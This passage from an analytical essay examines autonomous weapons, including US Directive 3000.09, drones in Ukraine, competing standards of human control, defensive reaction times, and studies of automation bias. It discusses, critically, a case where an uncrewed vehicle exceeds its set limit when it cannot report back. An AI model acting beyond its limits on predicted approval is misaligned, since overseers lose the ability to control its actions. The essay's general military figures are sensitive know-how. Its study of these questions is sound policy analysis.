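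The definition gets harder to apply between these cases. In Noah Tan's example, tanks scatter in the 20 minutes before a drone swarm arrives. At 20 miles an hour, a tank could be anywhere within about seven miles of its old position. That circle covers about 140 square miles, more than twice the size of the LOCAAS box. The order still names a particular formation, but in practice the drones would be searching a large area for anything that looks like a tank.

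If an operator chooses five particular tanks and a sixth drives into the area after launch, the sixth isn't a target. If the software would attack it anyway, the operator has in effect chosen a class of targets within a boundary. The Directive doesn't give a maximum distance, delay or number of targets at which a group stops being specific. The distinction matters less when the flight is short and the area is small, because few new vehicles can arrive.

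### Autonomous weapons restrained by doctrine

Some weapons, such as Anduril's Altius drones, count as semi-autonomous because of how people use them, even though they could do more on their own. Tan also describes early versions of the Switchblade 600, a US loitering munition. An operator kept control until the final dive, although the weapon could pursue a selected target without a data link.

The Directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review if they have no mode in which they are "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". This leaves a gap for drones whose software could make them function autonomously but whose maker and user describe no such mode. Two identical drones could therefore fall into different categories because their manuals differ. The Directive forbids commanders to use or modify a weapon outside its exemption without specific approval, but such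 a drone may have no technical limit to prevent this, so compliance may depend on people following the rule.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a force follows such a rule. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones hunting retreating fighters in Libya without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had acted autonomously. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says that an operator is meant to carry out the drone's precision strikes. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. Either the United States had developed no weapon that needed the review, or the categories let most weapons avoid it.

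### Who releases the weapon on current platforms

**Attack drones in Ukraine.** Drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides, according to Bondar and Mande of CSIS. In March 2025, Breaking Defense put the number of Ukrainian drones with autonomous final approach at about 10,000, or 0.5% of purchases. Bondar estimated then that Ukraine wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought that year. Such drones were reportedly three or four times as likely to hit. If so, equipping half the fleet would raise the average hit rate by a factor of 2 to 2.5.

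Trench Art, a military news site, reports that AI targeting reached short-range drones on a large scale in 2025 and fixed-wing "middle strike" drones in 2026. However, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found in June 2025 that such drones still needed an operator for tasks like identifying the target. A year later, Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, reported from Norway that people still flew the drones by hand until the last stretch. Because the drone is itself the weapon, there is no separate weapon release, and the pilot commits to the attack by choosing the target and letting the software finish.

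Ukraine uses small interceptor drones to destroy Russia's Shahed attack drones. With a system from the start-up MaXon, an operator selects the target and authorises the engagement, and the interceptor then guides itself, identifies the Shahed and homes in, according to a press report reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2026).

The evidence for machine-selected targets is stronger for Russian weapons, though most of it comes from Ukraine. Ukrainian intelligence says that the V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025, can find, choose and attack targets by itself. AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a study of Russian long-range weapons with the Molfar Intelligence Institute, relays similar reports about other drones and cruise missiles. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that investigators found an Nvidia computer module and readable object-recognition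 software in the wreckage. The software shows that the drone could recognise objects, but not that it chose the target, because a drone whose pilot marks the target may carry such software too. Bondar and Mande are inconsistent, writing first that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy, with Russia closest, and later that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

**Uncrewed combat aircraft.** Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat and Turkey's Bayraktar Kizilelma are under development as "wingmen" for crewed fighters. Wood and colleagues explain that a human in the air would give several of them broad orders rather than steer each one. Centaur, software from the German company Helsing, flew a Saab Gripen fighter in mock combat against a piloted Gripen, with a person on board to supervise. In the tiered model, the human commander would also approve each weapon release. The technology doesn't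 guarantee this approval, and Wood and colleagues list target selection and engagement among the tasks that developers could hand to AI.

**Uncrewed vessels.** Most armed sea drones still depend on a remote operator to steer them, identify the target and fire, according to CSIS. The US Project Whiplash aims to build autonomous armed jet skis and, in Just Security's view, could eventually produce a fully autonomous weapon. Scharre notes that the 2023 Directive would let the United States put an automatic defence system like Aegis on an uncrewed ship without senior approval if an operator supervises it.

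**Swarms.** The drones in a swarm share information and divide the work among themselves. Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, was a coordinated drone raid with some of these features. Operators selected the final target groups on their screens, and the drones could adjust their course after losing the signal, prioritise targets and detonate on impact. A person chose to use force against a group of targets, much as with the CBU-105, and software could determine some of the details.

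Larger swarms are mostly still plans. Bajak (2023) reported in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* that the Pentagon's Replicator programme aimed to field thousands of inexpensive autonomous vehicles by 2026. Its successor, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, began in late 2025 with $225 million, and the budget request for 2027 was about $54 billion. Wood and colleagues warn that a swarm adds another kind of lost link, because a drone may lose contact with the other drones or with the swarm's leader. Each armed drone then needs its own rule for whether to continue, wait or abort.

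### Jamming, reach and crews at risk

The main military argument for limited control is that radio links fail. Jamming, hills, distance and the curvature of the Earth can all cut them, which leaves most drones useless. A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex described hitting what appeared to be a Russian tank about 20 kilometres away. "Without additional guidance we wouldn't have reached it", he said in a Reuters report, according to The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*.

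Armed forces can also counter jamming with fibre-optic drones, which trail a thin cable that carries the video and commands. There is no radio signal to jam, so the operator can keep control all the way to the target. These drones make up 70% of those that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). The cable adds weight and limits range, which makes it a weaker substitute for autonomy on long flights. But its rapid spread shows that armed forces can often overcome jamming without giving software more authority.

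Uncrewed platforms also keep crews out of danger. Bondar and Mande report that after Iran shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, the operation to rescue its two crew members involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of people. This is a good argument for taking people out of the cockpit, but a remotely piloted aircraft would also have spared the crew, so it supports autonomy only where a remote operator can't do the job.

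In the CNAS paper, Work also argues that if policy required human supervision of each of the CBU-105's 40 skeets, commanders might use unguided weapons instead and harm more civilians. Supervising the skeets would take 40 operators, each with only seconds to react. The argument is convincing for a bomb dropped on a group that someone has just seen, but less so for a weapon that searches for an hour, because there is time to ask a person and more can change during the search.

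### How limits loosen in use

Critics of this tier worry that the limits will not last. Every request for human approval takes time, and Wood and colleagues expect that as combat gets faster, forces will come to see the person as a bottleneck. Ukraine's interceptors show how this could happen. An operator now authorises each engagement, but the company SkyFall is testing interceptors that would launch automatically when radar detects an attack. According to the Lowdown Blog, such advances may also let one pilot oversee several missions, which matters to an army short of people.

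Shooting down Shahed drones is a sensible place to loosen a limit, since a Shahed has no crew and intercepting it saves lives. But software that works well against drones may soon be on a weapon that attacks vehicles with people inside. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes Ukrainian companies building standalone modules for target recognition and final approach that work across different platforms.

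A limit can also weaken without anyone changing a rule. *«Знайшов – уразив»*, an October 2026 Radio Svoboda report by Мартищенко, quotes a Ukrainian soldier praising software that detects a target from a kilometre away and puts a box around it when the operator may not see it at all. If the operator accepts the box, the record will show that a person selected the target. But the software found it, and the person agreed with less evidence than a pilot who had spotted the target unaided would have had.

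US policy has loosened some limits and tightened others. Scharre shows that the 2023 Directive dropped the requirement for people to be located with certain automatic defences, and replaced a duty to "ensure" that weapons work as intended with one to provide "sufficient confidence". The Directive also added the geographic limit and required a new review when a substantial change takes an approved autonomous weapon outside its original approval. The Pentagon gave up LOCAAS, a working weapon, when it couldn't control the risk, which is further reason to doubt that limits always loosen. But the United States had other weapons, and a force losing most of its drones to jamming will find that choice much harder.

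## How lethal force is authorised

The limits that staff load into a drone determine where it may fly and what it may do there. Someone must still decide whether to attack a particular target. That person needs the authority to make the decision and enough knowledge of the target, its surroundings and the weapon to make it well.

Armed forces delegate the authority to use lethal force down the chain of command, and commanders often keep the riskiest decisions for themselves. The level of command that holds this authority can depend on the weapon. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, cites long-range missiles and scatterable mines as weapons with their own structures for release authority. Senior commanders remain responsible after they delegate. Under the First Additional Protocol, commanders must prevent violations by the people under them and act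 on those they learn about.

An Australian officer writing for The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, describes how little a commander may know. At 02:47 an AI system recommends a target. A coalition partner supplied the model, and analysts the commander has never met spent 16 hours studying the target's routine. The screen shows a confidence score of 0.94. The commander has 90 seconds to decide, including 30 for the legal officer's advice. The commander asks whether they are working to the partner's standard or their own, gets an answer, and authorises the strike.

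The score may only measure how closely the data match a pattern the model has learned. Even if it were a true probability, about one in 17 targets with that score would be wrong, and the score would not indicate who is nearby. The author proposes that the legal officer ask whether evidence independent of the AI shows the target is lawful, whether the expected harm is proportionate, where the data came from, and whether Australian rules allow the strike, regardless of the partner's rules. The last proposed question is what else the officer would ask with ten more seconds.

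The commander also needs to know what the weapon will do if the target moves, a civilian bus arrives or the communications link fails, because that determines how long the approval can safely last.

### From one shot to a whole mission

Approvals differ in how much they leave open. Take the missile launcher again.

If an officer approves one shot, someone has looked at the launcher moments before firing. If the shot misses, the crew must ask again.

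If the officer approves one launcher as a target, the approval applies wherever the launcher moves. The crew or the weapon may follow it, choose when to fire and perhaps fire twice.

An officer can also approve a class of targets in an area, such as any launcher inside a box on the map before 16:00. Because nobody has seen the individual targets, the officer has to judge proportionality by estimating the harm from attacks at every place in the box where a launcher might turn up. That is feasible in an empty desert and close to impossible in a town. Deveraux offers the US Navy's CAPTOR mine, used during the Cold War, as a precedent. It lay on the seabed, listened for submarines and launched a torpedo at one, but did not attack surface ships. It suited the open sea because few submarines carry civilians. It is a weaker precedent for US policy than it seems, because Directive 3000.09 excludes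 mines.

The broadest approval covers a whole mission, such as "stop this missile brigade from firing tonight". Software might then decide that fuel lorries matter more than launchers, and choose the order and means of attack, even though the officer approved only the aim and not a class of targets.

### What the competing standards would permit

All of these approvals could meet the US standard of appropriate human judgment. The Congressional Research Service explains that the standard requires human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why forces use a weapon. A 2018 US government paper calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ even between functions of the same weapon. This flexibility lets the standard apply to many weapons but also makes a breach hard to prove.

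At talks in Geneva in March 2026, the US delegation refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). The wording is close to NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The article also claims that commanders and operators must, in practice, be able to override a weapon's functions. This goes further than the Directive. The Department of Defense requires clear procedures for switching functions off, and its AI principles call for the ability to deactivate a system that misbehaves, but neither requires that an operator be able to stop every engagement.

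British policy, as The Cove quotes it, refers to "meaningful human control" exercised "through context-appropriate human involvement". The first phrase sounds stricter than the American standard, but the second allows much of the same flexibility. A person can be involved by approving a shot, supervising a system or setting its limits the day before, and the wording does not specify which of these a given context requires.

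Meaningful human control has the widest support. The Lieber Institute article reports that more than 70 states backed a binding standard of this kind in March, though the text under negotiation now uses "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The International Committee of the Red Cross, in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), urged states to preserve meaningful human control. But a review conference in November did not produce a treaty mandate because the United States and Russia opposed one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

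Definitions of meaningful human control vary, but Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, draw four common elements from earlier scholarship: operators have training and clear information; they can intervene and have enough time to do so; the system behaves predictably and reliably; and people are accountable for it throughout its life. Read literally, the second element would rule out an ordinary fire-and-forget missile, which nobody can recall after launch. Supporters of meaningful human control who want to keep such missiles have to apply the test to the whole attack rather than to the missile's flight.

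The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered a different account in 2018, with two conditions. Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant human reasons for acting and to the facts that bear on them. If a commander would call off the strike because patients had gathered near the launcher, the weapon's behaviour must change when patients gather. Under the tracing condition, the outcome must be traceable to at least one person who designed or used the system and who understood what it could do and their own moral responsibility for its effects.

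Neither condition requires a person to approve each strike. An officer who approves 1,000 names at 20 seconds each may fail both, despite having approved every strike. An automatic gun that responds only to incoming missiles might satisfy both without anyone approving a shot. The account has the advantage of testing whether human reasons affect the outcome, but tracking is difficult to measure. Engineers would have to know which reasons matter in a situation before they could test whether the weapon responds to them.

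Hepworth and colleagues want to replace control with "meaningful human command", a term Devitt introduced in 2023. They start from mission command, in which a commander states the purpose, the acceptable risk and the desired result, and leaves subordinates to work out how to achieve it. Under their proposal, the subordinate can be a machine, which may divide its task and delegate parts to other machines. They argue that continuous control fails when an enemy jams the link, and gives up the speed that makes autonomy useful.

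The paper's worked example involves an uncrewed vehicle carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to report back with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle sends a message, which fails, and takes the detour anyway. The commander approves it afterwards, and the paper presents this as mission command working well.

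For an ambulance, it probably is. With an armed drone, the same pattern would mean that software exceeded its limit because it predicted that the commander would have agreed, and the commander could only approve the strike after it had happened. This is the opposite of the Directive's rule for weapons that can't keep to their limits. The paper does recognise part of the difficulty, accepting that trust between commander and machine can't be mutual and that the intent to harm sets military robotics apart.

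Applied to four cases, the standards differ roughly as follows. The wordings leave room for other readings, especially the British one.

| Standard | A person approves each target | Missile defence with a supervisor | A drone without a link searches a box for an hour | Software chooses targets to achieve an aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate human judgment (US) | Permitted | Permitted, often without senior review | Permitted after senior review | Not ruled out, if time and area match the commander's intentions |
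| Context-appropriate human involvement (UK) | Permitted | Probably permitted | Depends on the context | Unclear |
| Meaningful human control, four elements | Permitted with enough time and information | Permitted if the supervisor has time to intervene | Ruled out | Ruled out if nobody can intervene |
| Tracking and tracing | Not sufficient by itself | Permitted if the system responds to the right facts | Ruled out unless the drone can respond to civilians and surrender | Very hard to satisfy |
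| Meaningful human command | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted within the commander's intent | Permitted within the commander's intent |

### Deveraux's framework and stale approvals

Deveraux argues that the debate focuses too much on the last moments of a strike. In his view, a human is always in the loop because people design a weapon, choose its mission and decide where and when to use it. He complains that "appropriate" appears nearly two dozen times in the short Directive but gives commanders no guidance on what to do. His own framework consists of certification, authority, restrictions and accountability.

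Certification means training and testing the people who plan with these weapons, as the Army already does for soldiers who call in fire from other services. The level of command with authority to use the weapons would depend on the risk. A joint task force or division might hold it for weapons that operate deep in enemy territory, and a brigade or even a battalion for less controversial ones. Deveraux warns that holding authority at too high a level would turn a tactical tool into a strategic weapon. If a certified staff completes the normal planning for a lawful attack, that would count as the appropriate human judgment needed to launch.

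Restrictions would come mostly from a checklist for each operation. Planners would set flight paths, engagement areas, permitted targets and how long a weapon may operate without human contact, and would explain why the situation calls for an autonomous weapon. Accountability would come from investigating unintended engagements and recording them in a shared database, like the one the Pentagon uses for aviation safety.

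In the launcher example, a division staff might draw the box, load the signature of a rocket pod, set 16:00 as the end time and order the drones to return if they find nothing. The commander who signs the order makes the decision to use force, perhaps hours before any drone sees a target. This makes it clearer than the Directive does who decided and what they had to do first.

But the commander's knowledge starts to go out of date immediately. Suppose there is a 10% chance in any ten minutes that civilians enter the part of the box where the launcher is. The chance that they have entered is about 2% after two minutes and 47% after an hour (1 − 0.9⁶ = 0.47). The 10% is invented, but any steady risk adds up over time. In Just Security, Noah Tan writes that letting a swarm hunt for scattered tanks one by one would arguably break the chain of human judgment behind the original approval, and that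 it is unclear whether the law could hold the approving commander responsible for what followed.

Time limits and small boxes reduce this risk, and Deveraux asks for both. But they only limit how old the information can get and don't alert anyone when the facts change. He accepts that people may not observe many of the strikes in a coordinated attack, and that some could happen without anyone knowing. In those cases, nobody can carry out the legal duty to cancel an attack when the facts change, unless the weapon can cancel it.

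One of his examples shows how much depends on the settings. He suggests that loitering munitions over an enemy supply route could attack whenever three or more vehicles are present, or when they identify a bulk fuel vehicle. The first rule would allow an attack on three buses of refugees. Elsewhere he suggests that policy could forbid attacks on wheeled vehicles that resemble civilian ones, but he prefers to leave most restrictions to commanders.

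The framework works best where the place itself is the target. Deveraux quotes a 2018 US paper that imagines an autonomous weapon confined to an enemy headquarters complex, and compares it to artillery fired at the same ground. The complex will probably still be a headquarters in an hour, although the risk to any civilians inside can change. But the lawfulness of attacking a supply route depends on who is driving along it at that moment. An approval for such a target could list the facts it relies on and expire when nobody can confirm them. This would preserve Deveraux's early planning but require a working communications link or a very short flight.

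### Defensive weapons and the time budget

Most armed forces require a person to approve each target but make one exception, for defence against incoming weapons. Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx (a radar-guided gun that ships carry as a last defence) can engage these weapons automatically while a person supervises. In this mode the system fires if the person does nothing, whereas a system that needs approval would not fire.

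A ship's radar can't detect a low-flying missile until it comes over the horizon. For an antenna 20 metres above the sea and a missile at 3 metres, the standard formula gives a distance of about 25 km. The missile then reaches the ship in 83 seconds at 300 metres a second, or 28 seconds at 900.

Only part of that time is available for a person to decide. If the crew needs 10 seconds to establish a reliable track, and wants an interceptor flying at 1,000 metres a second to hit the missile at least 5 km away, the time left for a decision is (25,000 − 5,000)/*v* − 5 − 10 seconds, where *v* is the missile's speed in metres a second. The second-shot row below allows another 3 seconds to see whether the first interceptor missed.

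| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From first sighting to impact | 83 seconds | 28 seconds |
| Left for a decision | 52 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Left if the crew wants time for a second shot | 41 seconds | None |
| Per missile, if ten arrive together and one person decides (single shots) | 5 seconds | Under 1 second |

The interceptor figures are illustrative, but they show that approval is feasible against one slow missile but not against a fast one or a salvo. Phalanx has even less time. If it opens fire at 1.5 km, the slower missile is five seconds away and the faster one less than two.

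The same figures give reason to doubt that supervision is a strong safeguard. A supervisor can't investigate much in seven seconds, and Deveraux concedes that human involvement in these engagements "might not be as meaningful as advertised". He places the important decisions earlier, when people position the system, set its rules and switch it on. The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke compare the arrangement to a minotaur, with the machine as the head and people as the body. Automated defences also sometimes kill the wrong people, as in the Patriot accidents in Iraq.

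The exception depends on more than speed. When an object descends towards a warship at 900 metres a second, its speed and course provide most of the evidence that it is a threat, and it usually has nobody on board. The defended area is small, the crew can switch the system off when the threat passes, and failing to fire may kill hundreds of sailors. The evidence is weaker against aircraft, since an airliner can resemble an attacker on radar.

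The US Directive exempts supervised defensive systems from senior review, but not from testing, legal review or the requirement for appropriate human judgment. The exemption is limited to "materiel targets", meaning equipment, but these can have people inside, as a piloted aircraft does.

### Drone swarms and offensive weapons

A drone swarm strains a defence through numbers more than speed. A propeller drone flying at 50 metres a second takes more than eight minutes to cover 25 km. If 100 arrive together, an operator who approves each engagement has five seconds per drone. Radar also tends to detect small drones late, and one first detected at 2 km arrives in 40 seconds.

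The Directive's exemption for defence against saturation attacks fits this case well, and so do most of the reasons for the exception. But the exception may be less necessary here, because with several minutes of warning an officer could select the whole swarm as a specific target group and let software assign an interceptor to each drone. A person would still have approved the attack on the swarm. Selecting the swarm as a group gets harder when drones approach from several directions or mix with friendly and civilian aircraft.

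Deveraux would go further with a "bubble" of small defensive drones that fly into enemy aircraft. An operator would normally supervise it on a tablet, but if the unit came under heavy attack, the commander could end the supervision to free the operator to fight. The bubble would then fall outside the Directive's exemption, which requires operator supervision. He also imagines the bubble moving ahead of advancing troops and hindering enemy air support, which could include piloted aircraft. That use would mostly lack the features that made automatic missile defence acceptable, namely a small, fixed area and targets with no one aboard.

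Pressure to approve counter-drone weapons is growing. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that a memo from the US defence secretary told officials to record any delay or denial of requests to use such weapons as a "risk of inaction". The memo concerns approvals to buy, field and use equipment and does not authorise autonomous fire, but having to report every refusal gives officials a reason to refuse less often.

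Offensive weapons rarely involve the same time pressure. An attacker usually chooses when to strike, and a launcher that may leave in an hour gives the attacker 43 times as long as the slower missile gives the defender. Deveraux expects analysts to argue that faster combat will require automatic attack as well. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of a Western press report, says that revised US targeting doctrine foresees AI starting actions under human control, while present rules have people start them. The source is weak, and "under human control" could mean anything from approving each attack to having a chance to stop it.

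Some attacks leave only seconds to act, for instance when a hidden gun fires and drives away. But the usual argument for offensive autonomy is that the enemy has cut the link. Defensive systems such as Patriot and Aegis are a weak precedent for this, because their crews can watch and stop them. Nobody can supervise a drone that is out of contact 50 km behind enemy lines, so its use depends entirely on the approval that someone gave before launch.

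## How well people check and supervise machines

People guard against a machine's errors either by reviewing its recommendations before anyone acts on them or by watching it work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Reviewers may accept bad advice or reject good advice, while supervisors may stop paying attention or notice a problem too late to understand it. The evidence on reviewing comes mostly from experiments, and that on supervising largely from accidents and older research on attention.

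### Reviewing a recommendation

Automation bias leads people to follow a machine's wrong advice (errors of commission) and to miss things because the machine did not point them out (errors of omission). In the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, people reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is better than their own judgment.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They practised five times with feedback, then judged ten aircraft in 7 or 10 seconds each, with parts of the picture hidden. After most answers, they received a suggestion that was randomly right or wrong and was said to come from an AI or a human analyst. They could then change their answers.

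Participants changed their answers after receiving a suggestion 23% of the time. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20% among people who knew least about AI, 25% among those who knew a little more, and 16% among those who knew most. A little knowledge seems to make people easier to sway, though only by a few percentage points. Some of the suggestions were right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake.

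In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point did the same task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and the public did so in 9.0%. For trials with wrong advice only, the modelled rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

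They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that aversion is much more common than bias. The 45% is probably too high, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer would then count as rejecting good advice. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, which makes about 524 trials with advice. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to have left out very few.

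The study can't show that military training made cadets harder to mislead. The cadets were better at the task to begin with, scoring 77% in practice against the public's 52%. The difference between the groups remained after adjusting for practice scores, but the public took the test in 2022, before chatbots were widespread.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much more deference. They told participants to imagine flying an armed drone and reminded them that mistakes could kill children. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with an enemy or civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants could then change their answer and choose whether to fire.

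The robot told all participants that it could make mistakes. When it disagreed with them, the 135 people in the laboratory version still changed their identification 58% of the time, and the 423 people in an online version did so 67% of the time. Accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the laboratory and from 65% to 41% online.

Holbrook and colleagues designed the task to create doubt, not to resemble real targeting, and they did not recruit soldiers. Participants also had some reason to change their answers. Those who switched had been only about 50% confident in their first answer, online participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, and nobody told participants whether their earlier answers had been right. Someone reviewing real targets can also lack this feedback, because it may take days to find out who was hit, or nobody may ever find out.

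The cadets could compare each aircraft with a guide, whereas Holbrook's participants had only their memory of a picture. This is probably a large part of why the cadets deferred less. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to software as its output gets harder to check.

### Soldiers who distrust the machine and doctors who follow it

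The largest recent military study found evidence against automation bias. *Black Box Warfare* (Shereshevsky, Shandler and Gross, 2026, Journal of Conflict Resolution) tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage (Shereshevsky, 2026, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*). More detailed information removed this difference.

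This is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically prefer a machine's recommendation to a colleague's, but much weaker evidence that they catch a machine's mistakes. Suppose, to use invented figures, that they approved 75% of the strikes officers proposed and 70% of those software proposed. That would count as aversion to the software even if the 70% included every bad strike. Likewise, extra detail is an improvement only if it helps people tell good recommendations from bad ones. When the security expert Schneier (2026) posted the abstract in *AI for Military Support*, a reader asked whether the soldiers had behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching.

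In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues showed Australian officer cadets video clips of a person approaching a friendly soldier and asked whether to shoot. Some clips had correct or wrong labels like those an image-recognition system would add. Neither the correct nor the wrong labels had a significant effect on the choices of 54 cadets who saw clear video, or of 27 others who saw darker, blurred video. In one set of clips, the researchers estimate that cadets chose correctly about 94% of the time when a man in uniform held a rifle, but 32% of the time when he held an unusually shaped camera. Cadets also stayed confident when they were wrong. The samples were small, so a larger study might have found a modest effect.

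In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military ethical decisions, no participant described blindly following a robot adviser, and several said they didn't trust a computer's morals. But people don't always know or admit what influenced them.

People deferred to machines more in medical experiments. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a test in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with help from a supposed AI. The advice was always right for the first ten images and wrong for 12 of the next 40. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced radiologists' from 82.3% to 45.5%.

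The closest tests with language models are also medical. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors who saw a biased answer from a model often failed to improve their diagnosis or made it worse, and showing them the model's reasoning didn't help. The direction of this effect is clearer than its size, because the estimated odds ratio could be from about 6 to almost 6,000. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which doctors showed significant automation bias when a language model was wrong.

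The military and medical findings conflict less than they seem to, because the Israeli study compared trust in software with trust in people, while the medical studies compared wrong advice with right advice. An officer could trust software less than a colleague and still miss most of the software's errors.

People can become worse at catching software's errors when the software is more accurate. Kahn and colleagues quote an earlier review that found more automation-bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. In an invented example, a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and reviewers catch 90% of the errors, so ten get through. If better software makes only ten errors but its reviewers have relaxed and catch 20% of them, eight get through. The software makes 90% fewer errors, but the number that get through falls by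 only 20%.

Errors of omission have received less attention. Kahn and colleagues could not measure them because participants could revise an answer only after getting a suggestion. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) warns of a related omission that occurs when AI determines which options a commander sees, as it can by producing a ranked target list.

### Watching a system at work

A supervisor may have nothing to do for hours and then a few seconds to act, and people are bad at this. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth simulated radar watching by asking people to watch a pointer move round a dial in steps and report an occasional double step. Within half an hour they were missing noticeably more of the double steps. Psychologists call this a decline in vigilance.

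Supervisors also lose situational awareness, their understanding of what is around them, what it means and what will probably happen next. A pilot flying by hand maintains this awareness as part of the job, but someone who has left a drone to fly itself for an hour has to regain it, usually after something has gone wrong. If that takes 15 seconds and a missile will hit in 10, the supervisor will understand the situation too late for even a working stop button to help.

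Alarms can help, but only if they are mostly right. An operator who has seen 19 false alarms has some reason to ignore the next one, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that false alarms often cause people to stop using an automated aid. Fatigue is another problem. In the undersea-threat experiment in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, software that pointed out possible threats did not improve detection when operators were alert. When operators using the software were tired, their detection did not decline, but they became more confident in their false alarms.

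In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish of Britain's defence laboratory list four situations in which people may be unable to supervise machines in real time: the communications link is down, events move too fast, there are too many systems, or the information is too complex. They suggest that people may then have to rely on limits set beforehand.

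Human control depends on six things, according to a list that grew out of NATO research. A person needs a real choice of actions, the ability to change what the system does, time to do it, an understanding of the situation, an understanding of the system, and the ability to predict its behaviour. A stop button provides only the ability to change what the system does. An operator who has the button but lacks the rest has what diplomats at the Geneva talks call "nominal human control", and may get the blame for an outcome they had little power to change.

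### How many platforms one person can supervise

Robotics researchers estimate this with a measure called fan-out:

platforms per operator = (time a platform can be left alone ÷ attention time per visit) + 1

If a drone can fly safely for 60 seconds without attention and each check takes 10 seconds, one operator can handle 60 ÷ 10 + 1 = 7 drones. The extra one is the drone being checked while the others fly alone. If each check instead requires a 30-second decision about using force, the operator can handle only 3 drones.

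| What the operator does at each visit | Attention time | Drones per operator |
|---|---|---|
| Routine check | 10 seconds | 7 |
| Routine check, plus 5 seconds to recall what this drone was doing | 15 seconds | 5 |
| Force decision | 30 seconds | 3 |
| Force decision, plus 5 seconds to recall | 35 seconds | 2 |

The formula assumes that the drones are alike, that they need attention in turn, and that the operator switches between them instantly and never rests. With seven drones, the visits fill the whole 70-second cycle, so the operator has no spare time. Targets also don't appear in turn. If three of the seven drones find one at once and each decision takes 30 seconds, the third drone waits a minute before the operator looks at it. The other four get no attention for a minute and a half, longer than they can safely be left. The formula is therefore better treated as an upper limit on the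 number of drones per operator than as a staffing plan.

Field trials with much bigger swarms seem to contradict it. In OFFSET, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA that ended with an exercise at Fort Campbell in 2021, one "swarm commander" directed more than 100 drones and ground robots. Julie Adams of Oregon State University and colleagues estimated the commander's workload from body-worn sensors. It often exceeded their threshold for overload, but only for minutes at a time, and the commander still completed missions.

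This was possible because the commander gave groups of robots orders, such as to surround a building, and software divided up the work. The robots carried no live weapons. If one person had needed 30 seconds to decide whether each of 100 drones should use force, making all the decisions would have taken 50 minutes.

Combat use has involved far more people per drone than the trials have. President Zelensky said that Ukraine used 117 drones in Operation Spiderweb, with a corresponding number of operators. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Ukrainian units using swarm software typically flew three drones together with a crew of three instead of nine, which is still one person per drone. The trials show that one person can direct a large swarm's movements, but not that one person can judge a hundred targets.

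### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid and grew worse because the units habitually relied on automatic settings.

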